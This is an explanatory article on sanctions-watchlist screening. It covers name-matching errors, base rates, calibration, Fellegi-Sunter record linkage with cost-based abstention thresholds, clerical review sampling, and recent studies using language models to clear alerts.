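# Calibrated abstention when language models decide whether a person is on a watchlist

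## What it means to decide that someone is on a list

Sanctions screening compares customers, and the people they pay, with official lists of people and organisations whose dealings the law restricts. Governments and the United Nations draw up these watchlists, and banks, insurers, lenders and payment companies check against them. In the United Kingdom, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, enforces financial sanctions. The most common measure, according to OFSI's *UK financial sanctions general guidance*, is the asset freeze, under which a bank that holds a listed person's money must not move it, must not make more available to that person, and must report it. Software usually makes the first comparison, and people decide the cases that remain. Researchers and companies have recently begun to give some of the decisions between these two stages to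 large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. All three face the difficulty of deciding whether a name and a few details on a list belong to the same person as a name and a few other details held by a bank.

### One customer, from search to escalation

In an invented example, Samir Haddad, a pharmacist in Leeds, applies for a savings account. The bank records his name, address, British nationality and date of birth, 3 May 1974. A sanctions list has an entry for Sameer Al-Haddad, an arms dealer born in Aleppo in 1974, but the entry gives no day or month of birth and no passport number.

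The bank's software begins with a broad search that scores how alike two names are. Some methods count the single-letter changes needed to turn one spelling into the other. Samir and Sameer, for example, are two changes apart. Other methods reduce a name to a code for its sound, and the best-known of these, Soundex, gives both names the code S560. The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), offers a public search page that scores names for similarity. The 2020 version of OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* combined Soundex with a comparison of characters. Setting the minimum score to 100 returned only exact spellings, while lowering it to 50 returned every name that the tool rated at least half similar.

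Mr Haddad scores above his bank's threshold, so the software raises an alert. The bank still knows very little at this stage, which OFSI calls a "name match". OFSI reserves "target match" for a customer who fits all the information on the list. In one of its examples, a customer shares a name with a Syrian general from the start of the civil war but is fifteen years old and was born in Britain. This is a name match, and the bank need do nothing more. In another example, the name is close, the date of birth is similar and the address differs. OFSI wants the bank to contact it immediately in that case, because the customer may be using a new alias.

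A first-line ("level-1") analyst now takes the alert. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the job as checking whether the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry, and whether the name is a different name or only another spelling. If the dates clearly conflict or the names are clearly different, the analyst can clear the alert and close the case. Neither is true for Mr Haddad, because the year agrees, the entry has no day or month to compare, and Sameer is an ordinary variant of Samir. The analyst therefore escalates the alert to a level-2 investigator.

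The investigator can ask for more information. OFAC's *When screening for sanctions, how do I determine if I have a valid match* (revised September 2026) suggests a birth certificate or a driver's licence. If Mr Haddad's certificate shows that he was born in Bradford, the investigator clears him. If it shows Aleppo, a true match is more likely, though two men called Haddad could have been born there in the same year. OFAC asks only for a "risk-based decision" on all the available information, so the bank may act while some doubt remains.

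How a bank handles that doubt depends on the country. OFSI invites firms that are still unsure to contact it. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) also recommended that firms without an exact match or other inside knowledge talk to the office before blocking a transaction. According to the September 2026 revision, however, OFAC does not confirm potential matches or false ones. An American bank can escalate an alert internally, but it should not count on the government to settle who the customer is.

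### Why names identify people badly

A matching name isn't enough to show that someone is on a list, most plainly because people share names. Thousands of law-abiding Americans have the same first and last name as someone on OFAC's main list, as the US Supreme Court noted in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The lists have also been growing, and each added name can match other people who share it. OFAC added 880 listings in 2017 and more than 3,000 in 2024, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*.

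Transliteration causes the opposite problem, since one person's name can have several correct spellings. In 2023, a person whom the UK had sanctioned at the end of 2020 used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland. Compared with the sanctions list, the passport had one changed and one added letter in the forename, no middle name, and one changed letter in the surname. The letter changes were common alternatives for writing Russian names in English. The differences produced no sanctions alert, and the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39 into and out of the account. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank's group already had the passport spelling on a commercial list, which it used to look for politicians but not for sanctions screening.

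Huyut measured the same weakness with invented customers. He took the Arabic-origin names of listed people, respelled them as a Turkish bank would (Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman), and ran a conventional name search. The search raised an alert on the right entry for 69% of the respelled names, compared with 100% for exact spellings. The other 31% never reach an analyst, human or automated, so later stages cannot catch them. Aliases can also be missed, because some are so vague that OFAC marks them as weak, and firms may leave those out of the search.

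A date of birth often distinguishes a customer from a listed person with the same name, but customer records and list entries too often lack one. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, reports in *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) that it found customer records with dates of birth that were absent, incomplete or placeholders. Some older American list entries also lack such details. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* (2026) reports that OFAC improved the identifying information on 22 entries, resolved 18 sets of duplicates and deleted some old targets whom nobody could screen for effectively. When a list entry contains only a name, an analyst has almost no way to clear a customer who shares it.

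### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false match is a decision that two records describe the same person when they describe different people. It can leave the person checked with a delayed payment, a frozen account, or a refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists* (2021) describes one such refusal in 2011, when a man trying to buy a car on credit learned that his name was on a "terrorist list". Even an alert resolved in the person's favour takes time, and over a quarter of the firms in the FCA's data needed three to five days on average to close a name alert.

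A missed match is the reverse error, deciding that the records describe different people when they describe the same person. It benefits the listed person and harms the public whose government imposed the sanctions, as well as the bank if the authorities find out. Bank of Scotland paid a £160,000 penalty, half of what OFSI would have charged if the bank's group had not reported the breach.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) lists similar costs to firms: penalties on one side, and extra reviews, slower payments and unhappy customers on the other. A bank that considered only its own interest would therefore search widely and escalate whenever in doubt, since a fine costs more than an analyst's time and the customer bears most of the inconvenience.

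A wide search raises more false alarms, and it can still lead to missed matches because people have to read the alerts and do so badly when they are tired or hurried. The FCA describes a wholesale bank whose analysts, under pressure to meet internal targets, bypassed mandatory escalation and missed the links between salary payments and a sanctioned ship-owner. In the Bank of Scotland case, a reviewer also had a chance to catch what the software had missed. Two weeks after the account opened, the reviewer searched the press for political connections and found that the customer was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had lifted them, when only the EU had. The customer's identity was no longer in question, but the reviewer closed the matter when someone else should have looked at it. The bank's instructions did not explicitly require staff to escalate every possible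 sanctions connection, and another £75,000 reached the account before anyone restricted it. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) concludes that front-line staff need to know when to escalate, whom to contact and how.

### A thousand wrong alerts for ten right ones

The number of alerts depends on the base rate, which is the share of compared pairs that are true matches. For example, a bank might have one million customers, ten of whom are on the list, and a very good matcher that catches 99% of listed people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

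- Listed customers flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Other customers flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000.

If the bank treated every flag as a match, it would make about 1,000 false matches and 10 true ones, so a flagged customer has roughly a 1% chance of being the listed person. The flag is still strong evidence, because a listed customer is 990 times more likely to be flagged than an unlisted one (0.99 divided by 0.001). In record linkage, the statistical matching of records, the logarithm of such a ratio is called a match weight. The chance of a match stays low because the odds before the flag were about 1 to 100,000, and multiplying them by 990 raises them only to about 1 to 100. For half the flags to be right, the matcher would have to wrongly flag one unlisted customer in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000.

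Staged review makes these numbers manageable. Suppose an analyst who checks fresh evidence, such as dates of birth, clears 99% of the wrong alerts and escalates 99% of the right ones. The investigator then receives about ten wrong alerts and ten right ones. An analyst who only looks at the two names again will tend to be misled by the same resemblance that triggered the alert, so the second stage will achieve much less.

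Real base rates look, if anything, lower. Among firms that reported screening to the FCA in 2024–25, 95% had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none in the payments they screened. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, calls the alerts "almost all false positives". A consultation response on the European Banking Authority's website cites an EU regulation to similar effect about transfers. The true rates could be higher than the FCA's figures suggest, because a firm cannot count the listed customers it has missed. When the FCA tested firms' systems, 90% of the alerts on exact names and 75% of those on slightly altered names identified the right party. These percentages cover only the alerts raised, so they don't show how many listed names raised none.

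Because so few alerts are true matches, accuracy is a poor measure of performance. An analyst who cleared all 1,010 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time but would let through every listed person the search had found.

### Calibration, ranking ability and abstention

A matcher can give a probability instead of a yes or no. Its probabilities can then be judged on two separate properties, calibration and ranking ability. The matcher is calibrated if pairs turn out to be matches as often as its probabilities predict, so that 80% of the pairs given a probability of 80% are matches. Ranking ability is how well it scores true matches above non-matches, regardless of the exact scores.

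A matcher can rank alerts well without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without ranking them well. Suppose two of ten alerts are true matches. Matcher A gives the two true matches a probability of 95% and the other eight 90%. Its ranking is perfect, but its calibration is very poor, because none of the eight alerts at 90% is a match. Matcher B gives all ten alerts 20%. It is perfectly calibrated on this set, because two in ten are matches, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which alert to read first.

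Choosing the right threshold fixes Matcher A's fault. A threshold of 92% gets every case right, while the more natural 50% turns all ten alerts into matches. Finding the 92% requires a set of cases with known answers. The fault also occurs outside toy examples. Huyut cites work by Gopal and colleagues (2026) on names in Indic scripts, where language models often failed to recognise the same person across scripts, although their scores still ranked true pairs well above false ones. A misplaced threshold caused much of the failure, but not all of it.

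Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a matcher is tested on pairs of which half are matches, and 90% of the pairs it scores at 90% are indeed matches. In a queue where only one alert in a hundred is a match, the same evidence supports a probability of about 8%, because evidence with odds of 9 to 1 multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 99 gives 1 to 11. The matcher still ranks the alerts in the same order, but its probabilities are now too high.

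Calibrated probabilities let a bank estimate how many listed people it will wrongly clear, which it cannot do with uncalibrated scores. If it clears 10,000 alerts that each have a true 0.1% probability of matching a listed person, it should expect to let about ten listed people through, and it can decide beforehand whether that is tolerable.

Abstention means declining to answer "match" or "non-match" because the evidence does not settle it. Before the birth certificate arrived, abstaining was right in Mr Haddad's case. A matcher that abstains on every pair never errs but saves nobody any work, so it should abstain only on doubtful pairs. Calibrated probabilities are one way to find them. Record linkage abstains by using two thresholds and sending the pairs between them to a person. The level-1 policy that Huyut tested can only clear or escalate, and it escalates both customers who are very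 probably the listed man and customers whose identity is unclear. That is a safe default, but the investigator cannot tell from the escalation which kind of case it is.

### Where language models come in

Language models have been used at several points in the process, mostly after the broad search. Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, propose a cascade in which exact and approximate string matching handle the easy comparisons and a language model handles the uncertain ones, because the larger models they tested were more than ten thousand times slower than the string methods. That delay matters much more for payments than for opening an account. Huyut uses the models to do the level-1 analyst's job and gives them the bank's written policy.

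OpenSanctions, which maintains an open database of sanctioned and politically prominent people, uses models to decide whether entries on different watchlists describe the same person. Its May 2026 article, *How LLMs are changing screening*, explains that a model can read biographies and notes, whereas older software needed neatly structured fields. Two Austrian records had a conventional similarity score of 0.97 because their job titles differed only in the village, Schlins in one and Schruns in the other. The model correctly judged them to be different people. OpenSanctions does not rely on either of its two model reviewers alone, and it sends a pair to a person when they disagree. Its customers have also begun to use language models on their own alerts, though it says most compliance teams are still deciding whether to use them at all.

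## How record linkage decides: match weights and two thresholds

Statisticians have scored pairs of records and rechecked the doubtful ones since the 1950s. Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, wanted to study how hereditary disease affected family size in British Columbia. To do this, they had to match each of 34,138 births to the parents' marriage in a file of 114,471. No item was fully reliable. Surnames changed spelling, people misstated their ages, and about one genuine pair in ten disagreed on at least one of the six main items.

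Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to bring together birth and marriage records whose two surnames had the same Soundex codes, and then to weigh the other details. If both records show a husband from Switzerland and a wife from New Zealand, the agreement is much stronger evidence of a match than if both show a couple born in British Columbia, which is a very common birthplace in the file. They measured the strength of each agreement by dividing how often it occurs in genuine pairs by how often it occurs in accidental ones. They then took the base-2 logarithm of this ratio so that they could add up the evidence from separate items. A total of 10 means odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a match (2 to the power of 10 is 1,024), and −10 means the same odds against.

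The procedure found about 98.3% of the possible links, and about 0.7% of its links were false. To find scoring errors, the team went back to the original registration forms for pairs that scored between −10 and +10 and compared the full Christian names. This range was an early review zone. Like all review zones, it would have missed errors in pairs with more extreme scores.

### From agreement to probability

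Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, gave the method a mathematical basis in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Each field has two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. Typing errors, nicknames and changes of name keep it below 1, so the UK Ministry of Justice's guide *The Fellegi-Sunter model* treats it largely as a measure of data quality. The u-probability is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records describe different people. Two strangers have the same sex about half the time but rarely have the same date of birth.

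A field that agrees has a match weight of log2(m/u), which is nearly always positive. A field that disagrees has a weight of log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is nearly always negative. A missing field adds nothing. The table gives invented but plausible values for a bank's customers and a watchlist.

| Field | m | u | Odds multiplied by, if it agrees | Weight | Odds multiplied by, if it disagrees | Weight |
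|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.8 | 0.10 | −3.3 |
| Forename | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | 0.10 | −3.3 |
| Date of birth | 0.95 | 0.00004 | 23,750 | +14.5 | 0.05 | −4.3 |

The calculation also needs the prior odds of a match. If one compared pair in 100,000 is a true match, the prior odds are about 1 to 100,000, and their base-2 logarithm is −16.6. Adding the weights to this number gives a total W, and the probability of a match is 2^W/(1 + 2^W).

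- Both names agree and the list gives no date of birth: −16.6 + 9.8 + 6.5 = −0.3. The odds are 0.81 to 1, a probability of about 45%.
- Both names and the date agree: −0.3 + 14.5 = 14.2. The odds are about 19,000 to 1, a probability of about 99.995%.
- Both names agree and the date conflicts: −0.3 − 4.3 = −4.6. The odds are 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 4%.

A matching date multiplies the odds by 23,750, but a conflicting date only divides them by 20, because at an m of 0.95 one listed person in twenty would appear in the bank's records under a different date. Clearing an alert because the dates conflict, as Huyut's level-1 policy allows, is sensible if recorded dates are nearly always right, since an m of 0.999 reduces the 4% to 0.08%. It is less sensible for people who may be using false papers.

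Mr Haddad's list entry gave only a year of birth. If a shared year has an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.02, it multiplies the odds of a match by 47.5, which would raise the probability from 45% to about 97%. His figure would be lower because his names only resemble the listed ones, and two strangers are more likely to have similar names than identical ones. Matching software usually accounts for this by giving partial agreement its own m and u.

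The prior odds matter as much as any field, and they depend on which pairs the bank compares. If the bank compared each of its million customers, ten of them listed, with each of 1,000 list entries, it would have a billion pairs and ten matches, or one match in 100 million pairs. If two names agreed, the probability of a match would then be 0.08%, and an agreeing date would raise it only to 95%. The prior odds are much higher if the bank starts from the alerts, but then it must not count the names at full weight again, because the broad search has already selected those pairs for their similar names.

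### The fewest pairs for a given risk

Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. Fellegi's *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage* explains a possible link as "don't know". This is abstention, and the pair goes to clerical review. Whoever runs the matching first sets one limit on the share of non-matching pairs that the rule may wrongly accept, and another on the share of true matches that it may wrongly reject. The rule then accepts pairs above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one, and leaves the rest to a person. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule using the same comparisons can stay within both limits and send fewer pairs to review.

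*Weights in Computer Matching Applications and an Information Theoretic Point of View* (Kirkendall, 1985) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each record contains a surname (m = 0.90, u = 0.05), a first name (m = 0.85, u = 0.10) and a sex (m = 0.95, u = 0.45), and both error limits are 5%. The three fields can agree or disagree in eight ways, sorted here by how much more likely each pattern is among matches than among non-matches.

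| What agrees | Share of true matches | Share of non-matches | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.7% | 0.2% | 323 | Match |
| Surname and first name | 3.8% | 0.3% | 14 | Match |
| Surname and sex | 12.8% | 2.0% | 6.3 | Match |
| First name and sex | 8.1% | 4.3% | 1.9 | Review |
| Surname only | 0.7% | 2.5% | 0.3 | Non-match |
| First name only | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.08 | Non-match |
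| Sex only | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0.04 | Non-match |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 47.0% | 0.002 | Non-match |

Accepting the top three patterns wrongly accepts 2.5% of the non-matches. Accepting the fourth would raise this to 6.8%, over the limit. Rejecting the bottom four patterns loses 2.6% of the true matches, and rejecting one more would raise the loss to 10.7%. A person reviews only the pairs that agree on first name and sex but not on surname.

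The proof rests on the sorting. Every pattern that the rule accepts uses up some of the allowance for false matches and spares some true matches from review. The ratio measures how many true matches each unit of allowance spares, so the rule does best by taking the highest ratios first, much as a traveller with a weight limit packs whatever is worth most per kilogram. The same reasoning, from the bottom of the table, applies to rejections. A rule that simply counted agreements, accepting three, reviewing two and rejecting fewer, would also respect both limits, but it would send 24.7% of the true matches to review instead of 8.1%. (The full theorem allows a random choice among borderline pairs, so as to use up each limit exactly. A bank would have trouble explaining that to a customer.)

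Fellegi and Sunter point out that the proof does not use the prior odds. Each limit is a share of one kind of pair, so the result holds however rare matches are. This makes the limits easy to set badly for watchlists. At the bank with a million customers, a 5% limit on false matches would permit about 50,000 of them. The bank would need a limit of one in a million to expect no more than one false match.

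Evidence from the US Census of Agriculture suggests that the savings are real. Winkler's *Matching and Record Linkage* (1993) compares the removal of duplicates from the census's mailing lists in two census years, with both scaled to six million records. In 1987, under an improvised rule, clerks reviewed 28.9% of the records, which took 14,000 hours. In 1992, with software built on the Fellegi-Sunter model, they reviewed 19.7%, which took 6,500 hours. Yet the share of records identified as duplicates rose from 14.1% to 20.9%. The comparison does not isolate the theorem's contribution, because the 1992 software also handled typing errors better, which must account for some of the improvement.

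The theorem covers only rules that use the same coded comparisons, so a reviewer who also has a passport or a biography may do better than the best rule for names and dates. Data quality still limits the best rule, which can make many errors when only names and dates are available. In *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, Schnell and Weiand (2026) simulated linking official registers for a population of 80 million and found between 500,000 and a million missed matches per register in some plausible scenarios.

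### Thresholds from costs

Few people at a bank could say whether missing 1% of listed customers is tolerable. They may find it easier to argue about costs. Tepping's *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* (1968) bases its decision rule on costs. For each probability of a match, the rule selects the action with the lowest expected cost.

Let p be the probability of a match, and let r, A and B be the losses from a review, a false match and a missed match. Assume for now that the reviewer always finds the right answer. The expected loss is then (1 − p) × A for accepting the pair, p × B for rejecting it and r for reviewing it. Accepting is better than reviewing when (1 − p) × A is less than r, which means p is above 1 − r/A. Rejecting is better than reviewing when p × B is less than r, which means p is below r/B. Pairs with p between r/B and 1 − r/A should go to a person.

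Suppose that a review costs £20, a false match £2,000 and a missed match £100,000. The bank should accept matches above 99% and reject those below 0.02%. The customer at 99.995% is accepted as a match, and the one at 45% needs a review. The one at 4% also needs a review, although he is probably not a match. Clearing him without one would cost about £3,900 on average, compared with £20 for the review. Even if a missed match cost only £1,000, the lower threshold would be 2% and he would still go to review. Clearing him without review is cheaper only if a missed match costs less than about 26 times as much as a review.

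Without a reviewer, the two thresholds would merge into one at A/(A + B), which is about 2% with these costs, and the bank would save money by treating the customer with a 4% match probability as the listed man. Abstention therefore protects innocent customers as well as the bank, at least where the authorities punish missed matches severely.

The answer also depends on whose costs go into A. A wrongly frozen account may cost the customer a great deal and the bank very little. If the bank enters only its own loss, say £100, the upper threshold drops from 99% to 80%, and one in five customers accepted as matches at that level would be the wrong person. The cost to the customer of delay during a review belongs in r, as does the cost of reviewers' mistakes. A higher r narrows the zone in which review is worthwhile.

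Tepping's example was a magazine publisher that matched orders to its list of subscribers and had more than three options. While it made further enquiries, the publisher could provisionally treat an order as coming from an existing subscriber or from a new one. At the publisher's estimated costs, a firm match was best when the probability of a match was above 92%, a provisional match from 64% to 92%, a provisional non-match from 19% to 64%, and a firm non-match below 19%. Waiting without treating the order as either was never the cheapest option. A bank that escalates an alert can similarly hold the money or let it move in the meantime, though sanctions law may leave it no choice.

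Costs and error limits lead to the same kind of rule. As Binette and Steorts note in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), the probability of a match rises with the ratio m/u, so a threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. In the invented bank, probability thresholds of 99% and 0.02% correspond to summed match weights of 23.2 and 4.3. If the prior odds change, the same probability thresholds correspond to different weights.

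### Fields that go wrong together

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent given whether the pair is a match. Among true matches, an error in the name must not make an error in the address more likely, and the same must hold for accidental agreements among non-matches. Real fields often break this condition. In an example from Fellegi's tutorial, two strangers who are both called Mary are almost certain to agree on sex, so that second agreement should add hardly any weight. Fellegi suggests that independence might hold if all agreements on first name shared one code, instead of having separate codes for women's and men's names. Kirkendall would calculate the probabilities for first name and sex jointly.

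On a watchlist, the same fault can push a customer over the upper threshold. Suppose the records also give nationality, with an m of 0.95, and one in 200 random pairs of people share the listed man's nationality. Agreement then multiplies the odds by 190 and raises the probability for the customer with two matching names from 45% to 99.4%, enough to accept the match automatically. But names and nationalities are correlated. If one in five of the strangers who share both names also share the nationality, the correct multiplier is 4.75 and the probability is 79%, so the case should go to a reviewer.

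Correlated errors can also make the score too low. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, a study of English hospital records, scored the day, month and year of birth as separate fields, with m-probabilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91. With those values, a date that differs in all three parts divides the odds by about 3,100 instead of 20, and the customer with a 4% match probability falls to 0.03%, barely above the threshold for clearing him without review. Three separate typing errors would be very unlikely, but a single placeholder date, of the kind the FCA found in customer records, can make all three parts wrong at once.

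Researchers linking infection records from English laboratories to children's intensive care admissions had this problem. According to *Linkage, Evaluation and Analysis of National Electronic Healthcare Data* (2013), the match weights were still changing after three rounds of estimation. Records without a health service number often lacked a surname as well, and disagreement on the date of birth lowered a pair's total weight too much.

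Fellegi and Sunter warned that without independence the weights could lose their meaning as probabilities, but they believed that linking would still work well if the files contained enough identifying information. Their argument defends the method's ability to rank record pairs, but it does not show that the probabilities are calibrated.

### Estimates, common names and rival candidates

Usually nobody knows which pairs are true matches, so software estimates the m- and u-probabilities from the unlabelled pairs, most often with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. The procedure starts with guessed values for m and u, uses them to calculate each pair's probability of being a match, recalculates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the values stop changing. Splink, free software from the UK Ministry of Justice, works this way. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot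 Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) names Splink and fastLink, a package for the R programming language, as the most widely used implementations of the Fellegi-Sunter model.

Such estimates are hard to make for a watchlist because there are few true matches to learn from. With ten true matches, one misspelt surname changes the estimate of m for surnames by ten percentage points. A bank could estimate m from other material, such as known aliases or past cases, but m varies between groups of people. For names transliterated through several systems, exact agreement might have an m of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A differing surname should then only halve the odds, whereas the weight in the table above divides them by ten.

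The u-probability varies even more, because some names are common. In Kirkendall's adjustment, if a share p of the population has a certain surname, a matching pair has that name on both records with a probability of about p, and a non-matching pair with a probability of about p × p. The ratio is 1/p, so a rarer name is stronger evidence. If the surname in the worked example belonged to one person in fifty instead of one in a thousand, the probability of a match when both names agree would fall from 45% to about 4%. Name frequencies also vary by place. Winkler notes in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006) that "Martinez" is much rarer in Minneapolis than in Los Angeles. A bank that used national frequencies for customers from one community would overestimate the strength of their matches with the list.

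The model also scores each pair without considering the others. Suppose that three customers share the listed man's names and none has a usable date of birth. Each scores 45%, so the probabilities add up to more than 100%, even though at most one customer can be the listed man. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) treat "no match" as one more candidate and make all the probabilities add up to 100%. Each customer then has a 24% chance of being the listed man, and there is a 29% chance that none of them is. For addresses, the Ministry of Justice instead requires the best candidate to beat the next best by a set margin, as it describes in *Choosing a matching threshold*.

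Neither correction suits every watchlist. A listed person can open two accounts under slightly different names, and some lists contain the same person twice. A rule that allows only one match could then clear an account that belongs to a listed person.

### When the scores are not probabilities

These faults harm the probabilities more than the order of the pairs. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021) report in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that rankings by match weight are relatively resistant to errors in the model, while reading the weights as probabilities requires stronger assumptions. For example, when Lam and colleagues tested Splink on 50,000 historical records, the pairs in one band had an average predicted probability of 2%, yet 71% of them were true matches. The bands were still in the right order. However, the cost formulas rely on accurate probabilities, and a bank that rejected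 everything below 3% would have discarded those matches.

Some match scores look like probabilities but are not. Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, from the manual of a commercial matching product, describes a score between 0 and 1 that leaves out the prior odds. The customer with two agreeing names and no date would score above 0.9999 on that scale, although the probability of a match is 45%. The company tells users to treat the number as a ranking score, but a hurried analyst could easily mistake it for a probability.

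People therefore often set thresholds by looking at the data. In the hospital study, researchers inspected a histogram of the weights, tried cut-offs of 10, 20 and 30, reviewed the kinds of links that each would add, and settled on 21.5. A threshold chosen this way often works poorly on other data. In *Automatically finding threshold in probabilistic linkage*, White (2025), of the UK's Office for National Statistics, ruled out a constant threshold because the range of scores varied between administrative datasets. The Ministry of Justice likewise advises users of its address matcher to choose thresholds using labelled data.

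This work is still necessary despite the optimality theorem. Sadinle and Fienberg, who extended the model to more than two files in *A Generalized Fellegi-Sunter Framework for Multiple Record Linkage* (2012), say their own rule's optimality depends in practice on well-calibrated probabilities. Tepping's method for getting them was to sample pairs from each class and have at least two people judge each sampled pair. A bank could do the same with its alerts, and a few hundred near the upper threshold might be enough to reveal a gross error. The lower threshold is much harder to check. Among 10,000 pairs with a true match probability of 0.02%, reviewers should expect two matches, so the bank would have to label tens of thousands of pairs to tell 0.02% from 0.05%.

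## What clerical reviewers can settle

In record linkage, clerical reviewers decide whether two records match when the pair falls between the two thresholds. They also label samples of other pairs to check that the thresholds are in the right place. Both tasks are slow, and both assume that a reviewer can tell from two records whether they describe the same person.

Lam and colleagues, at NHS England and partner universities, published a framework in August 2026 for allocating a limited review budget. They designed it mainly to estimate how many true matches each part of the score range contains, but they suggest similar methods for sorting doubtful cases near a threshold.

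### Where to spend the budget

The framework first divides the candidate pairs by predicted probability of a match into ten bands of roughly equal size. Within each band, it groups the pairs by their pattern of agreement. For example, two pairs might both score 70%, one because the names agree but the birth dates share only a year, and the other because the birth dates agree but the surnames differ. The first could be two people with a common name, and the second could be one woman before and after her marriage. The model may be right about one pattern and wrong about the other, so reviewers need to see some of each.

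Lam and colleagues then use two numbers to measure how ambiguous each record is. Both come from the probabilities described above, which add up to 100% across a record's candidates and "no match". Matchability is the probability that the record matches any of the candidates. Conditional perplexity is the effective number of plausible candidates if one of them is right. If q is each candidate's share of the matchability, the perplexity is exp(−Σ q ln q). It is 2 for two equally likely candidates, 3 for three, and close to 1 when one candidate has nearly all of the matchability. The table gives three invented list entries, with a bank's customers as the candidates.

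| List entry | No match | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C | Matchability | Conditional perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong candidate | 5% | 93% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 1.1 |
| One doubtful candidate | 51% | 49% | – | – | 49% | 1.0 |
| Two equal candidates | 2% | 49% | 49% | – | 98% | 2.0 |

Customer A has a 49% chance of being the listed person in both of the last two rows, so the reviewer can't distinguish the two cases from A's score alone. When A is the only candidate, the reviewer has to find out whether he is the listed man. If a second customer is equally likely, one of the two is almost certainly the listed man, so the worst mistake would be to clear both, and the reviewer needs a detail on which they differ.

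Bands, patterns and ambiguity levels (and, in the test, gender) split the pairs into many groups, and reviewers label a random sample from each. For a group of N pairs with an expected match rate p, the sample needed to estimate the true rate within a margin w, with 95% confidence, is

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) × N / (3.84 × p(1 − p) + w² × (N − 1)).

With 1,000 pairs and an expected rate of 50%, reviewers must label 278 to get within 5 percentage points of the true rate, but only 88 to get within 10. With 20 pairs they must label all 20 to get within 5 points, so small groups add quickly to the reviewers' work. Lam and colleagues allowed a margin of 3 points in the top bands and 7 in the bottom ones, and set tighter margins for ambiguous records. Tighter margins in the top bands suit the removal of duplicates, where the main danger is an automatic false match. A bank that is more worried about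 missed matches would set the tighter margins in the bottom bands.

It would also have to set the band boundaries differently. About 48% of the candidate pairs in the test were true matches. In a queue where one alert in a hundred is a true match, a perfect ranking would put every true match in the top tenth and none in the other nine bands.

### What a smaller review loses

The test used the same 50,000 historical records for which Splink's probabilities were far too low. The broad search produced 478,307 candidate pairs, and the file shows which are true matches. The first design sampled 109,479 pairs (22.9%), and the second, which widened all the margins by the same factor, sampled 34,263 (7.2%). Over five runs of each, the average error in the estimated overall match rate was 4.2 percentage points for the first design and 9.3 for the second. The table shows the errors for some of the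 bands.

| Band | True match rate | Average error with 22.9% reviewed (points) | Average error with 7.2% reviewed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.2% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 27.0% | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| 7 | 72.5% | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 89.2% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 (highest) | 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The smaller review had almost no effect on the estimates for the top bands, because nearly every pair there is a match and a small sample is enough to confirm it. In band 5 the smaller review was close to useless, since an error of 23 points on a true rate of 27% could mean an estimate of 4% or 50%.

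Part of the problem may be the value used for p, the group's match rate. Nobody knows this rate before the review, so the framework uses the model's average probability, with a minimum of 5%. The model put band 5 at about 0%. For a group of 1,000 pairs and a margin of 5 points, the formula would then give a sample of 69, but a true rate of 27% requires 233. A badly calibrated model therefore leads to too little checking where it is most wrong.

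Small samples cannot explain all of the error, though, so some of it must be systematic. With the larger review, the overall estimate was off by 4.24 points on average and by 4.28 in the worst of the five runs. Random sampling error would have varied from run to run and, with more than 100,000 pairs, should have been well under one point. In the lowest band, the estimates can only have been too high, because almost none of the pairs there were matches. The exact figures may not carry over to another file, but the middle bands should still be harder to estimate, since a mixed group always needs a larger sample than a uniform one.

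The smaller review also represented the patterns of agreement less accurately. In the top band, about 60% of the sampled pairs would have needed a different pattern for the sample to match the band, compared with 41% in the larger review. A small sample can easily miss a matcher's failure on one rare pattern, such as a placeholder date of birth. The mix of ambiguous and unambiguous records hardly changed, as Lam and colleagues had intended.

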